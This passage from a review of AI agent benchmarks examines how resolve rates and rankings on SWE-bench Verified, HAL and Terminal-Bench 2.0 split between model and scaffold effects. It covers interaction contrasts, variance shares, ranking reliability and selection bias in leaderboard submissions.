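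The scaffold ability estimates are also uncertain, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds occurred only once. Ge and colleagues observe that a scaffold seen once with a strong model tends to get a high ability estimate, as expected when the prior determines how credit is split between model and scaffold.

Liu and colleagues tested for interactions directly, using the interaction contrast from a two-by-two experiment. After correcting for the number of tests, they found a statistically significant contrast in six of the nine cases in which two models had run in the same two scaffolds.

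Their clearest example compares Agentless with a scaffold from the software company EPAM. The contrast was 15.1 points. The table combines it with the resolve rates that Bulut gives for three of the cells, which together imply a value of about 50 percent for the fourth:

| | EPAM | Agentless |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | about 50% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 38–39% |

EPAM's scaffold is slightly better than the other scaffold for Claude and much worse for GPT-4o, but Claude leads with both. Someone choosing a scaffold needs to know that the better one depends on the model, but this wouldn't mislead someone who only wanted the better model. Bulut checked the order of models in 15 such comparisons and found that it reversed in two, both with small gaps.

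The reversal also depends on the choice of EPAM submission. The 53 percent is an average of three submissions with the same model, which resolved 39.6, 55.4 and 62.8 percent of the tasks. If only the lowest were used, EPAM would trail Agentless by about 10 points with Claude and 12 or 13 with GPT-4o, and the interaction would nearly disappear. The significance test resampled the tasks but not the submissions, so it doesn't account for variation between submissions. When Liu and colleagues used the best submission for each pair instead of the average, five of the nine contrasts remained significant.

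Some interactions may also come from the unit of measurement. EPAM's scaffold beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4, which had less room to improve. The choice of unit can't explain a reversal, however, because the higher of two resolve rates is also higher in logits.

Liu and colleagues found that an additive formula fits their data closely, with an *R*² of .989 on 20 scaffold-model pairs. The fit is less impressive than it looks because, with 10 scaffolds and 7 models, the formula has 16 adjustable parameters for 20 scores. Even random scores would give an average *R*² of about .79.

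Bulut's results are consistent with both sides of the disagreement. On both benchmarks, removing the pair effect made the fit significantly worse, so model and scaffold abilities aren't strictly additive. But the pair variance is small compared with the differences between models, so an additive formula can still predict most results well. Ge and colleagues warn that this may change as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

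### Rankings of runs and rankings of models

A benchmark may rank agents correctly even when it predicts their scores badly. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) studied whether a subset of tasks could replace a full benchmark. It proposes keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier runs solved, which removes 44 to 70 percent of the tasks.

In one test, Ndzomga selected the tasks using runs from all scaffolds but one, then predicted the full results of the remaining scaffold's runs. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation was .92, but the *R*² for the scores was only .65. For example, predicted scores of 60, 50 and 40 percent would rank three runs correctly even if their real scores were 45, 35 and 25 percent.

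Each agent uses the same scaffold on the selected tasks as on the full benchmark, so the test compares two rankings of the same model-scaffold pairs. It doesn't show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes.

Hardy and colleagues measured the agreement between scaffolds on data from HAL, the leaderboard with nine benchmarks. Their measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is close to 1 when two scaffolds rank the same models similarly and close to 0 when the rankings have little in common. It ranged from .15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to .85 on CORE-Bench Hard. In Ndzomga's test, the rank correlation on Online Mind2Web was above .90.

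The two results are compatible, because a leaderboard can rank model-scaffold pairs reliably without ranking models reliably. On the small version of SWE-bench Verified, Hardy and colleagues estimate a reliability of .99 for ranking pairs and .54 for ranking models.

Even model-scaffold pairs may be too close to rank at the top of a leaderboard. The thirty best SWE-bench Verified submissions that Liu and colleagues examined span only 8.8 points, and McNemar's test found no significant difference between neighbouring submissions in any of the 29 comparisons. An average prediction error of 7.4 points is almost as large as the whole span.

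### Cost and performance on HAL

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on HAL, accounted for the cost of each run, and came closer to the view that scaffolds matter more than models. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of HAL's generalist agent at about a hundredth of the cost.

The analysis first predicted each score, in logits, from the run's price and benchmark. Adding the scaffold's identity then improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity. But stronger models often cost more, so controlling for price may already have removed part of the difference between models. The result therefore applies to performance at a given price and does not show whether the choice of scaffold or model changes the score more overall.

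Without that control, Hardy and colleagues found no clear difference on HAL between the variation across models and the variation across scaffolds. The standard deviation was 0.78 logits for models and 0.79 for scaffolds, and the interval for scaffolds was 0.06 to 1.74. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds had run on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a scaffold's effect from the benchmark's.

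The effect of a new scaffold also varied by benchmark and model. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks from scientific papers, Gundlach and colleagues found that the specialised scaffold made all the models they compared cheaper to run and more accurate. On the general-assistant benchmark GAIA, another specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

### Why the shares disagree

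The scaffold accounted for 88 percent of the variance in the controlled three-by-three grid and 8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. As in the crossed experiments, the share depends on which models and scaffolds are in the sample.

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 estimates make this easy to see. In the table below, the scaffold variance stays at 0.22 and the pair variance at 0.10, and only the spread of the models changes:

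| Standard deviation of model effects | Model | Scaffold | Pair | Chance that two models keep their order in another scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 logits, as estimated | 88% | 8% | 4% | 91% |
| 0.60 logits | 53% | 32% | 15% | 79% |
| 0.10 logits | 3% | 67% | 30% | 53% |

For the last column, let *r* be the model variance divided by the sum of the model and pair variances. This ratio is the correlation between the models' abilities in two scaffolds. If the effects are normally distributed, the chance that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order in both scaffolds is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

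Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 55 models of very different strength, so its data resemble the first row. The grid is near the last row because its models are closely matched. Scaffolds had a larger effect than models in the grid, even though the scaffold averages spanned only 10 points, compared with almost 30 for the nine scaffolds that ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified.

The same table shows why a high correlation between scaffolds isn't enough to rank two closely matched models. A reference scaffold can reliably separate a strong model from a weak one, but its ordering of two nearly equal models may be little better than chance.

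### Teams choose their combinations

None of these leaderboard estimates is causal, as Bulut and Liu et al. both acknowledge about their own results. Teams choose a model and a scaffold together, tune them to each other, and decide which results to submit. If a company tries five models in its scaffold and submits only the best combination, the other four never enter the data. Pair effects may then look smaller than they are, and predictions for untried pairs may be too optimistic.

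Skilled teams may also have early access to strong models and more time to improve their scaffolds. Bulut's method assumes that model and scaffold effects are independent, so when strong models tend to be paired with strong scaffolds, it can attribute part of one's effect to the other.

The leaderboard studies also don't measure the effect of retrieval helpers separately, because a scaffold effect combines the effects of the search tools, prompts, context management, retries and stopping rule. Gundlach and colleagues note that their data aren't detailed enough to separate these parts. Rombaut suggests controlled comparisons that would separate them, such as running the same model in scaffolds with identical loops but different methods of shortening the context.

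A statistician could instead label each scaffold by whether it has a retrieval helper and compare the average effects of the two groups. The connected core of SWE-bench Verified is too small for this comparison. Even if five of its ten scaffolds had a helper and the method estimated every scaffold effect perfectly, the difference between the groups would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.1 logits. For a task with an even chance of being solved, that is about 26 percentage points, far more than the gains of a few points usually reported in experiments with search helpers.
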